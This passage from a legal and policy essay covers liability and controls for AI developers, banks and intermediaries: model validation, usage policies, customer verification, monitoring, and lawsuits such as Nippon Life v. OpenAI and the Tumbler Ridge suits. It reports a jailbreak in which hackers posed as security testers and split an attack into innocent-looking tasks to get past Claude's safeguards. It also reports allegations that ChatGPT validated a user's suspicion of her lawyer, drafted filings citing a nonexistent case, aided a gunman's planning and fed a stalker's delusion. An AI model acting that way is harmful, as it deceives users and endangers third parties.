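To classify a use by risk, a bank may consider how serious a wrong decision would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how autonomous the system is, how sensitive its data is and where the model came from. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers. The drafting assistant might look low-risk if the lender considers only the text it writes, but it looks riskier if the lender's software automatically approves loans based on that text.

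The OCC treats third-party and vendor risk as one of the framework's sixteen components, and groups it with testing, documentation and internal audit as sources of evidence that controls continue to work. Elsewhere in the framework, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation when it relies on a third party's model or one that changes continuously. It may also revisit its privacy review when the model or its provider changes.

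None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, Morrison Foerster's lawyers think the framework gives banks an idea of what examiners may ask, and a sensible bank will probably want answers ready.

### Checking the supplier

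The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's separate *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) covers every stage of a bank's relationship with a supplier and calls for more care with riskier and more complex relationships. Because it covers relationships rather than models, it still applies when the supplier sells generative AI.

The agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two. The proposal drops the 2023 text's long lists of things to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A bank could accept a technology supplier that has a short track record, does not permit site visits or cannot share certain information,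 if it decided that other factors made up for this. A bank would still be liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities on its behalf.

The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish the new text. Like the 2023 guidance, the new text would not be binding.

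Both versions leave a problem for models sold through an API. The lender buys from the software firm, which buys from the developer. Bankers call such indirect suppliers "Nth parties". In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), banking trade groups ask regulators to make clear that banks need not manage Nth parties directly. The request is reasonable because the lender has no contract with the developer and cannot make it answer questions. But a lender that does not check the developer depends on the software firm to do so, and a small software firm may have no validation staff.

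The same trade groups suggest using the Bank Service Company Act, a federal law that lets regulators examine companies performing certain services for banks. Regulators already want to look more closely at core providers, the firms that run banks' basic account and payment systems. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators complain these firms sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt banks' efforts to investigate them. Since this can happen even with firms that banks have bought from for decades, banks cannot assume that a foundation model developer will be more forthcoming.

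### How supervision differs from tort

Bank supervisors make the buyer investigate a model before it harms anyone, whereas a tort case usually begins afterward. An examiner can question a bank about a model that has never caused a loss. This is useful for risks that are hard to prove later, such as a model that slightly overstates the creditworthiness of thousands of borrowers.

But supervision exists mainly to keep banks sound and law-abiding, and SR 26-2 gives victims no right to sue. Someone whom the fraud ring impersonated would need another claim against the lender, such as negligence, and courts have disagreed about whether a bank owes a duty to someone who is not its customer. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's highest court held that a bank that carelessly issues a credit card to an impostor owes no duty to the person impersonated. But a federal trial court in Tennessee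 let a similar negligence claim proceed in *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007). Even where a victim can sue, she usually cannot see what examiners found, because bank regulators keep their findings confidential.

A victim who shows that the lender owed them a duty could use the guidance as evidence of what careful lenders do. The lender would reply that the agencies call the guidance non-binding and that it excludes generative AI. A jury could accept both points and still think the lender should have tested the tool before relying on it.

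Tort law can also impose a duty to warn on a developer whether or not its contract mentions one, while the bank guidance gives the developer no duties to the bank. The bank must understand the model, but it can get the developer's test results only by contract, usually through the software firm. A bank with a large budget can insist on receiving them, but a small lender often has to accept standard terms.

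The two systems can still affect each other. If a bank's validators found a weakness and the bank used the model anyway, the developer has a good argument that its silence about that weakness made no difference. If the bank asked about the weakness and the developer refused to answer, the developer can hardly claim later that it relied on the bank's expertise. Both sides should therefore keep records of the bank's questions and the developer's answers.

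### Validating a general-purpose model that keeps changing

A bank cannot validate a foundation model for everything it might do, but SR 26-2 ties validation to a particular use. A bank can test whether one version of a model does one job well enough, such as summarising a business's accounts without inventing figures.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to assess, because nobody can trace an answer back through the model's weights the way a validator can trace a credit score back to a borrower's income and debts. The agencies accept that for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating their theoretical construction. Most of the evidence about a foundation model therefore has to come from testing its outputs.

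Such testing takes a lot of work. If a bank checks 300 summaries and finds no invented figures, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of invention is below 1 per cent, provided that the 300 resemble the summaries it will need in practice. Detecting a change takes many more summaries. The bank would need roughly 2,300 from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an update had raised the rate from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. With an update every two months, it would have to grade about 14,000 summaries a year for this one use. Software can do some of the grading, but the bank would have to check the software too.

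Developers often let API customers choose a dated version of a model that stays the same until the developer retires it, which makes validation much more practical. The software firm usually chooses the version, so the bank needs the firm's promise not to switch versions without telling the bank. The developer may also change the filters around the model without changing the model itself, and a stricter filter could block many of a lender's ordinary questions about bankruptcy.

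A bank that wants to validate its use of such a model therefore needs several things from the developer:

- A version label that changes whenever the developer alters anything that affects the answers, including filters.
- Notice before an update, and enough time with both versions to run the same tests on each.
- The developer's own results on similar tasks, including the number of cases tested and the failures it found.
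- Enough detail about the training data to judge whether the model has already seen the bank's test questions. If it has, the results may look better than they should.
- Permission to attempt misuse. A bank's testers who ask for forged payslips look just like the fraud ring, and the developer might suspend the account.

The developer could provide all of this without revealing its code or weights, but it would have good reason to resist some of it. Keeping old versions running costs money, and an old version may lack the latest safeguards. If a developer discovers that its model will help anyone steal from bank accounts, it should fix the model that day, without waiting for every customer to finish testing. The contract could allow emergency changes if the developer immediately tells customers what it changed, so that they can limit their use until they have tested the new version.

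Developers also won't want to answer hundreds of slightly different questionnaires. The FDIC hopes to create an independent standards body that would help certify whether banks' suppliers meet regulatory guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a body could examine a developer's testing and update procedures once for many lenders too small to do so themselves. It could not test each lender's use of the model, because that depends on the lender's customers and what the lender does with the model's answers.

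Even excellent validation would not have stopped the fraud ring, because the assistant was working as intended. To catch the fraud, the lender would have had to test its whole process, for instance by having staff submit false applications written with the assistant and counting how many were approved. It could have done that without the developer's help.

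## Set limits on use and on who gets access

A bank's tests protect only the bank that runs them, but the developer can restrict every customer at once by forbidding some uses in its contracts and refusing to supply some customers.

### What developers forbid

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including API customers, businesses that buy through a cloud host or reseller, and the end users of their products. None of them may use the models to break into computer systems without permission, design weapons or run scams. The policy also bans making false "financial or employment records", which is almost exactly what the fraud ring in the loan case did.

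Anthropic allows other uses with conditions. If a model recommends whether to approve a loan, hire someone or change a patient's medication, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The business must also tell the person affected that it used AI. A lender that let its drafting assistant decide who is creditworthy would break these rules unless a loan officer reviewed each decision. The rules probably don't apply if the assistant only drafts the application and the lender's separate software approves the loan.

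These conditions used to be narrower. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* confined them to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also need OpenAI's approval for national security work. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bans fraud and malware. It also bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare, unless a human supervises them.

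Developers rely on customers to pass limits on to people the developers never deal with. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to tell their users to check factual claims in the output, and hold customers responsible for everything done under their accounts. Anthropic (2024) required customers who bought through Google's cloud to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their users followed Anthropic's policy. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers and accountants, posts an older version of that policy on its website among its third-party restrictions.

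If the software firm in the loan case leaves these limits out of its own terms, the developer can cut off the firm's access but probably has no contract with the fraud ring to enforce.

Some limits depend on who the customer is. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using certain models through its API. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a company that tests hospitals' networks with the hospitals' permission might get help that the filters would otherwise block. If Anthropic suspects a customer has broken its policy, it may warn the customer, slow their access, or suspend or close the account.

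### What a limit does in law

Terms like these are one way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. They work best against someone who agreed to them. If a lender promises to use a model only for drafting and then scores borrowers with it, the developer can end the contract, perhaps claim damages, and cite the broken promise if the lender sues. In a design case, the limit is evidence of what the developer intended the model for.

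The people whose names the ring used made no promise to anyone. They can argue that the ban on false employment records, like a warning, shows that the developer foresaw this kind of fraud. This is a poor reason to write a shorter policy. Forged payslips are such an obvious risk that a jury would probably find them foreseeable even without the ban, and the developer would then have no limit to point to.

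Setting a limit and not enforcing it can increase the developer's legal risk. Courts often let jurors treat a company's failure to follow its own rules as evidence of carelessness, though not as proof. A company that advertises enforcement but doesn't carry it out also risks a consumer protection suit. If a developer knowingly tolerates a customer's breach for a year, a court may decide that it has given up the right to cut the customer off without notice, though many contracts include a clause meant to prevent this.

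OpenAI's ban on tailored legal advice shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer enforces a limit. The law firm Baker Donelson observed in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for legal and medical advice. The legal information site FindLaw asked ChatGPT for a contract between a writer and an agent, and got one with a recommendation to consult a lawyer. A general template is arguably not tailored advice, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI ignores its own ban. A claimant would have better evidence if she asked a model for a forged payslip and received one.

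### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A pending case brought by the insurer Nippon Life tests how much terms of use matter when the plaintiff never agreed to them. Graciela Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that a year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case, and she uploaded his message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said he was, so she fired her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case.

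A judge refused the motion in February 2025, finding that Dela Torre had merely had second thoughts. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The insurer attributes dozens of filings in the two cases to ChatGPT, including one that cited a nonexistent court decision.

In March 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in a federal court in Chicago. It seeks $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. By suing over deliberate interference with a contract, Nippon Life may avoid the limits on recovering financial losses for negligence. But it must then prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended her to break it.

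Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. It also points to the systems and human reviewers that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that OpenAI answers that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model. To accept this argument, the court might have to treat a customer's messages on a company's computers as known to the company, even if no employee has read them.

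Both sides cite the terms of use. OpenAI argues that users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. That agreement does not bind Nippon Life, but it is some evidence that OpenAI did not intend anyone to break a settlement. OpenAI adds that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool.

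Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, and calls the delay complicity. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) describes the new ban as a "sword, not shield", because it suggests that OpenAI recognised the risk but changed only its terms. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* also focuses on what OpenAI built rather than on its disclaimers.

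The timing gives Nippon Life only limited help, because OpenAI's earlier policy already restricted tailored legal advice by businesses building on its API, though not by people using ChatGPT directly. Federal courts also don't let claimants use a later precaution to prove that the defendant was at fault before it, because that could discourage companies from making improvements. Claimants can still use the precaution for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant denies this.

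Kalish points out that Nippon Life based its claim about practising law on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, not on a 1917 statute that bars corporations from giving legal services. He thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But stopping chatbots from giving any legal help would leave some people who cannot afford a lawyer with nobody to ask.

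OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, and the request was still pending on 9 October.

OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if Dela Torre had used another company's legal app built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's earlier restriction would have applied to that company, which would also have written the app's instructions and decided whether a lawyer reviewed the answers.

### What the developer must know about a customer

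Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable for negligent entrustment if the friend crashes. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) applies this rule to anyone who supplies a thing to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. "Reason to know" means that the supplier already has information from which a sensible person would infer the danger, and does not require the supplier to investigate.

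In June 2012, Janet Delana phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. She gave her daughter's name, date of birth and social security number. Two days later, the shop sold the daughter a pistol, which she used to kill her father. Missouri's highest court held in *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016) that the mother could sue for negligent entrustment.

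Connecticut's highest court rejected this kind of claim in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), brought by families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The rifle had passed from its maker to a distributor, a shop and then the killer's mother. The families argued that nobody should sell such a weapon to civilians at all. The court required them to show that the sellers had reason to expect misuse by the particular person they supplied. It allowed a separate claim about how the companies marketed the rifle.

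The developer in the loan case resembles the rifle maker, because it knew nothing bad about the software firm. Its position would be much worse if a lender had sent it forged applications and the number of the account that produced them, and it had kept serving that account. Section 390 covers things supplied "through a third person", so having the firm as an intermediary would not necessarily protect the developer. A developer can also refuse service at any request, whereas a gun shop can refuse only before the sale.

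Even then, the claim might fail. Section 390 covers movable goods, and access to a model on someone else's computer may not qualify. It also covers only physical harm, so it is a better fit for a customer who injures patients by attacking a hospital's systems than for one who commits loan fraud.

The rule also encourages developers to avoid learning about their customers, because a company that asks nothing has less reason to know. Ordinary negligence law can partly correct this, since a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have asked. Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem by requiring brokers to check their customers.

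### What stockbrokers must check

Some stockbrokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking the orders first. In 2010, SEC chair Mary Schapiro compared this to giving your car keys to an unlicensed friend and letting him drive alone. That November, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which bans the practice.

Under the rule, a broker's automatic controls must block an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would take the customer over a credit limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must restrict the connection to people it has approved and keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better, but it must investigate the other broker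 first and remains responsible for the result.

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers before trading opened on 1 August 2012, and the update reactivated an old function on that server. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened that day, but nobody acted on them.

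The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders left the firm. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's own software caused its losses, so we can learn little from the case about customers who misuse their access. Wedbush Securities is a closer comparison. It gave thousands of largely anonymous foreign traders access to US markets without keeping control of the risk settings on the platforms they used. In November 2014, it admitted breaking the rule and agreed to pay $2.44 million.

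Every request has to pass through an API gateway, as it would through a broker's connection, so the operator can block a request before it does harm. Letting the customer control the settings is risky in both cases. If the software firm can switch off the filter for forged documents, it may do so as soon as the filter annoys paying users.

But a mandatory check is harder to design for a developer than for a broker. A computer can compare an order's price and size with fixed limits, whereas a false loan application can look just like a true one. The developer also has less reason to check if no rule requires it. A broker usually has to cover a customer's trades if the customer can't pay, but the developer loses nothing when the ring defrauds a lender.

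The broker's rule would be easier to adapt to AI agents that move money. A payment has an amount and a recipient, so whoever runs the payment tool could block any transfer above $5,000 to a new recipient until a person approves it.

### Three grades of access

Developers could ask for more evidence as the possible harm increases. The following scheme has three grades:

| Grade | Typical uses | Evidence from the customer | Limits that remain |
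|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Recipe apps, homework help, trying out the model | Working email address and payment method; acceptance of the usage policy | Full safeguards and a low spending cap |
| Verified business | Products that handle loans, medical information or children's data | Company registration; ID of a responsible person; description of the product; its terms for users; a contact for reports of abuse | Full safeguards; a new check if the product's purpose changes |
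| Approved use | Testing for security flaws, research on dangerous microbes, agents that make large payments | Evidence for the particular job, such as a professional licence, a laboratory's safety approval or the system owner's written permission; a list of users | Adjusted safeguards for that job only, with an expiry date |

If a large bank's security team wants help attacking the bank's own systems, the developer should adjust its safeguards for that team and that work, and leave the bank's customer-service chatbot on the ordinary settings. Being a large bank should not be enough to get approved use.

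The loan assistant belongs in the middle grade. When the software firm applies for access, the developer should ask how the firm will stop one account from applying for loans under forty names. If the firm answers that lenders check identities, the developer can ask to see the contract term that requires them to do so.

Checking the firm's registration would not expose the fraud ring, because the ring uses the firm's product and never applies to the developer for access. A determined criminal could also register a company or use a stolen ID. Verification mainly makes it harder to return after a suspension and gives the developer someone to contact when it finds a breach (see "Decide what to monitor and when to act").

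The developer should keep the evidence and act on it. If the developer approves a customer that describes its product as a tool for writing employer references for people who never had the job, the application form could be the victim's best evidence against the developer.

### What these checks cost

Companies that collect identity documents can lose them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who breached a supplier may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A developer can reduce this risk by paying a specialist to check the document and report only whether it is genuine, provided the specialist then deletes it. Requiring every end user to prove their identity would be much harder to justify, especially for a product people ask about their health or their legal problems.

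Verification also favours established companies. The two founders of the medicines app may have no registered business yet, and an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for her. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation making developers responsible for downstream risks could encourage them to be too restrictive. To limit this, a developer could accept several kinds of evidence, such as a reference from a university or a record of responsibly reported security flaws. It should give reasons when it refuses someone and let someone who did not make the decision review it.

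A developer can also use these powers against its competitors. Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build competing products or train competing models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was buying the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI.

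US law generally lets companies choose their customers, so a developer may be entitled to refuse one for commercial reasons. But a customer applying for approval has to reveal its plans to a company that might soon compete with it. The developer should keep those applications away from its product teams, and should not describe a commercial refusal as a safety measure. If it often mislabels refusals this way, courts will have more reason to doubt its explanation when it does refuse a customer for safety.

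### Models that anyone can download

None of this works once a developer releases a model's weights. The developer can attach a licence that forbids fraud and sue anyone who breaks it, but it can't suspend an account or recall the copies. Williams and colleagues note that developers have less oversight of how people use open models, and cite research showing that people can cheaply undo safety training while keeping most of a model's abilities. A developer that wants to verify customers therefore has to decide to do so before it releases the weights.

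Open models also affect claims against developers that sell only API access. If the fraud ring could easily have downloaded an open model that wrote equally convincing applications, the developer can argue that refusing the ring would not have prevented the loss. The victim could answer that the ring chose the API because it was easier to use or produced better results, and the developer's records might show how heavily the ring relied on the API.

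## Decide what to monitor and when to act

A developer that sells access through an API can watch for misuse as it happens, and then has to decide when to suspend a user and when to call the police. In 2026, victims of several attacks sued OpenAI over such decisions.

### Who can see what

In the loan case, each business holds a different part of the evidence. The developer can read requests from all its customers unless a contract prevents it, but it cannot see who typed them. The software firm knows each user's login, device and payment card. The lender has the applicant's identity documents and the number of the bank account that received the money.

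Suppose the fraud ring spreads 300 false applications evenly across assistants made by three software firms, and all 300 name the same invented employer. Each firm sees 100 of them among thousands of honest ones. Only the developer could notice the name recurring across all three firms' traffic. The developer might still mistake the invented employer for a large, real one, whereas a lender could phone to check whether it exists.

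OpenAI lets API customers narrow this gap by attaching a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. A developer can then see that one person sent forty of the applications, and can block her without learning her name or cutting off the whole firm. The codes are less useful if the firm doesn't notice that one person has opened several accounts.

Companies further up the chain also need to hear about misuse from those below them, but a lender that discovers the fraud may have no reason to tell the software firm. US financial privacy law restricts what lenders can share about their customers but makes an exception for preventing fraud, so the lender could usually send the firm a list of the loan applications that led to its bad loans.

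### Contracts that forbid keeping data

Under its standard API terms in 2025, OpenAI kept requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It did not store the text of customers it approved for "zero data retention". Hospitals, banks and law firms want such terms because stored text can leak and a court can order a company to hand it over. European data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it.

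A developer with a zero-retention customer can still run an automatic filter on each request as it arrives. But it can't compare past requests, and a filter that examines one application at a time would probably pass all 300 of the ring's. Deletion also destroys evidence, because people often discover a loan in their name months later, well after a 30-day log has been deleted.

The developer could keep records that reveal less. In 2025, Anthropic's rules let it keep its safety filter results even for customers with zero-retention agreements. In the loan case, the developer could store a scrambled version of each employer's name, count how often it recurs, and delete the application. If the contract forbids even that, the developer should require the software firm to keep the logs and search them on request.

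A developer that agreed to store nothing will say in court that it could not have known about the ring. Jurors might accept this defense if the customer were a hospital using the model to summarize records. They would probably be less sympathetic if the developer had given the same terms to a lending start-up it never checked.

### From a flag to a report

Monitoring usually begins with software that scores conversations for signs of forbidden use and flags the worst for people to read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers refer cases with signs of serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, where structured criteria are used to assess the risk. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the police instead approach the company for a user's data, it requires valid legal process or a good-faith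 belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

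An Anthropic report from August 2025 described a Telegram bot built to help people run romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, and its builder advertised Claude as one of its models. Developers would normally tell an intermediary about suspicious users, but here the intermediary was the bot's builder, so a warning would have tipped off the criminals.

Developers choose which cases to publish, so their threat reports can't show how much misuse they miss. A claimant could still use the reports as evidence of what a developer can detect when it tries.

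### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. She had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI provides to consumers directly rather than through another company.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police, because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. The company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

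O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means or time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the June account. Chief executive Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

The timing of that change could matter in court. O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had consulted experts on its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were already in force on 10 February, the victims can ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. The rule against using later precautions to prove fault might then not protect OpenAI, because it covers only precautions taken after the harm. The minister said after the shooting that OpenAI would review old cases under its new standards, but the company did not specifically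 confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

No court has tested the allegations about what OpenAI's staff recommended in June 2025 or how the company's leaders responded. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and wanted to contact the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, alleges that the leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

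By November, OpenAI faced 41 suits in a California federal court from survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district. The province's premier blamed 30 of the suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

In its first motions to dismiss, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death law could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

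On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all the suits on other grounds. They argued that they had no duty to warn police of impending violence, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games. The speech argument applies better to claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

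On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret. She found that OpenAI had given no specific, compelling reason for secrecy, particularly because the press had already published many of the messages (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She set the release for 8 December but held back conversations containing practical advice on weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue in these cases".

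This order dealt with public access to the logs and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. Corley does not appear to have ruled on the motions to dismiss by 5 December.

In the order, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, other developers will find it harder to cite that law as a reason for staying silent. Even where the law applies, it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life.

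### Florida State University and a stalking case

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also concern ChatGPT, again with no intermediary. One plaintiff, a widow, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the attack, also sued in August 2026.

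In Florida, OpenAI's defence is that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That defence would be much harder to use in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI admits that people reviewed the attacker's account eight months before the attack. Unless similar evidence emerges in Florida, the victims there will have to show that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, or rely on what ChatGPT told the gunman.

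In a third dispute, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but that employees restored it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company failed to warn people named in his chat logs. She also alleges that OpenAI did nothing useful after she identified herself as his target, when, if her account is true, it knew whom to protect.

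### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

US tort law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians asked campus police to detain him. Officers decided he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

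California's highest court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to outsiders. A therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Under a later California statute, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that impose such a duty and 17 that allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

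Courts disagree about liability when a threat names no victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did. California's highest court held that the county had no duty to warn, because nobody could have identified the victim. That year, a federal court in Nebraska let a claim proceed over a psychiatric patient who had fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub. If Van Rootselaar named no target in the conversations that OpenAI reviewed, *Thompson* would help the company.

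Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a therapist's because ChatGPT played that role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the plaintiffs may point out that Altman has called for chats to have the kind of privacy people get from "a therapist or a lawyer or a doctor", as Futurism reported.

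Lior would cautiously extend the duty to warn to developers. She reasons that a developer, like a therapist, may have special knowledge of a danger, but owes its users less confidentiality, so a warning conflicts less with its role. This argument is uncomfortable because it uses people's weak privacy online as a reason to weaken it further. Lior also sees a practical advantage, because a court could apply ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

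She takes the opposing arguments seriously. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a developer's reviewers may have less expertise and only text to go on. A chatbot also has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, and many of them write about violence with no intent to commit it. A broad duty could also push companies to monitor everyone and give governments access to what they find.

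The argument for a duty is strongest when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user is likely to hurt someone identifiable. It is much weaker when software has flagged a conversation that nobody has read. It is also weaker when the developer sells through an API, because the developer has no relationship with the end user and may not know their name. A firm that builds a counselling app on the model is more like a therapist than the developer is.

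### Why most flags are false

Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious violence. Its detector catches 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. It therefore flags 95 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

If the developer sent every flag to the police, officers would investigate about 105 harmless people for each dangerous one. Many of the harmless people would be novelists, gamers or employees venting about their boss.

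The developer therefore needs people to review flags before reporting anyone. Suppose the reviewers pass on 90 per cent of the true flags and correctly dismiss 98 per cent of the false ones:

| Stage | People planning violence | Everyone else | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Passed on by reviewers | About 86 | About 200 | 30% |

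Seven in ten of the people reported to police would still be harmless, and about 14 of the dangerous people would escape notice. Reviewing the flags at 20 minutes each would also take about 3,400 hours, or a month's work for roughly 20 people.

With a stricter threshold, reviewers would report fewer innocent people. If they required the user to have mentioned a target and a time, they might report half of the true flags and 0.2 per cent of the false ones. About 70 per cent of reports would then be correct, but more than half of the dangerous people would go unreported. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was closer to this one, but the company has since changed its criteria, accepting more false reports in order to miss fewer attacks.

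Van Rootselaar's account looks like an obvious case now because we know what she did. A fair jury would want to know how many other accounts looked similar in June 2025. Rejecting a recommendation to call the police would be hard to defend if employees had made only three that month, and easier if they had made 3,000.

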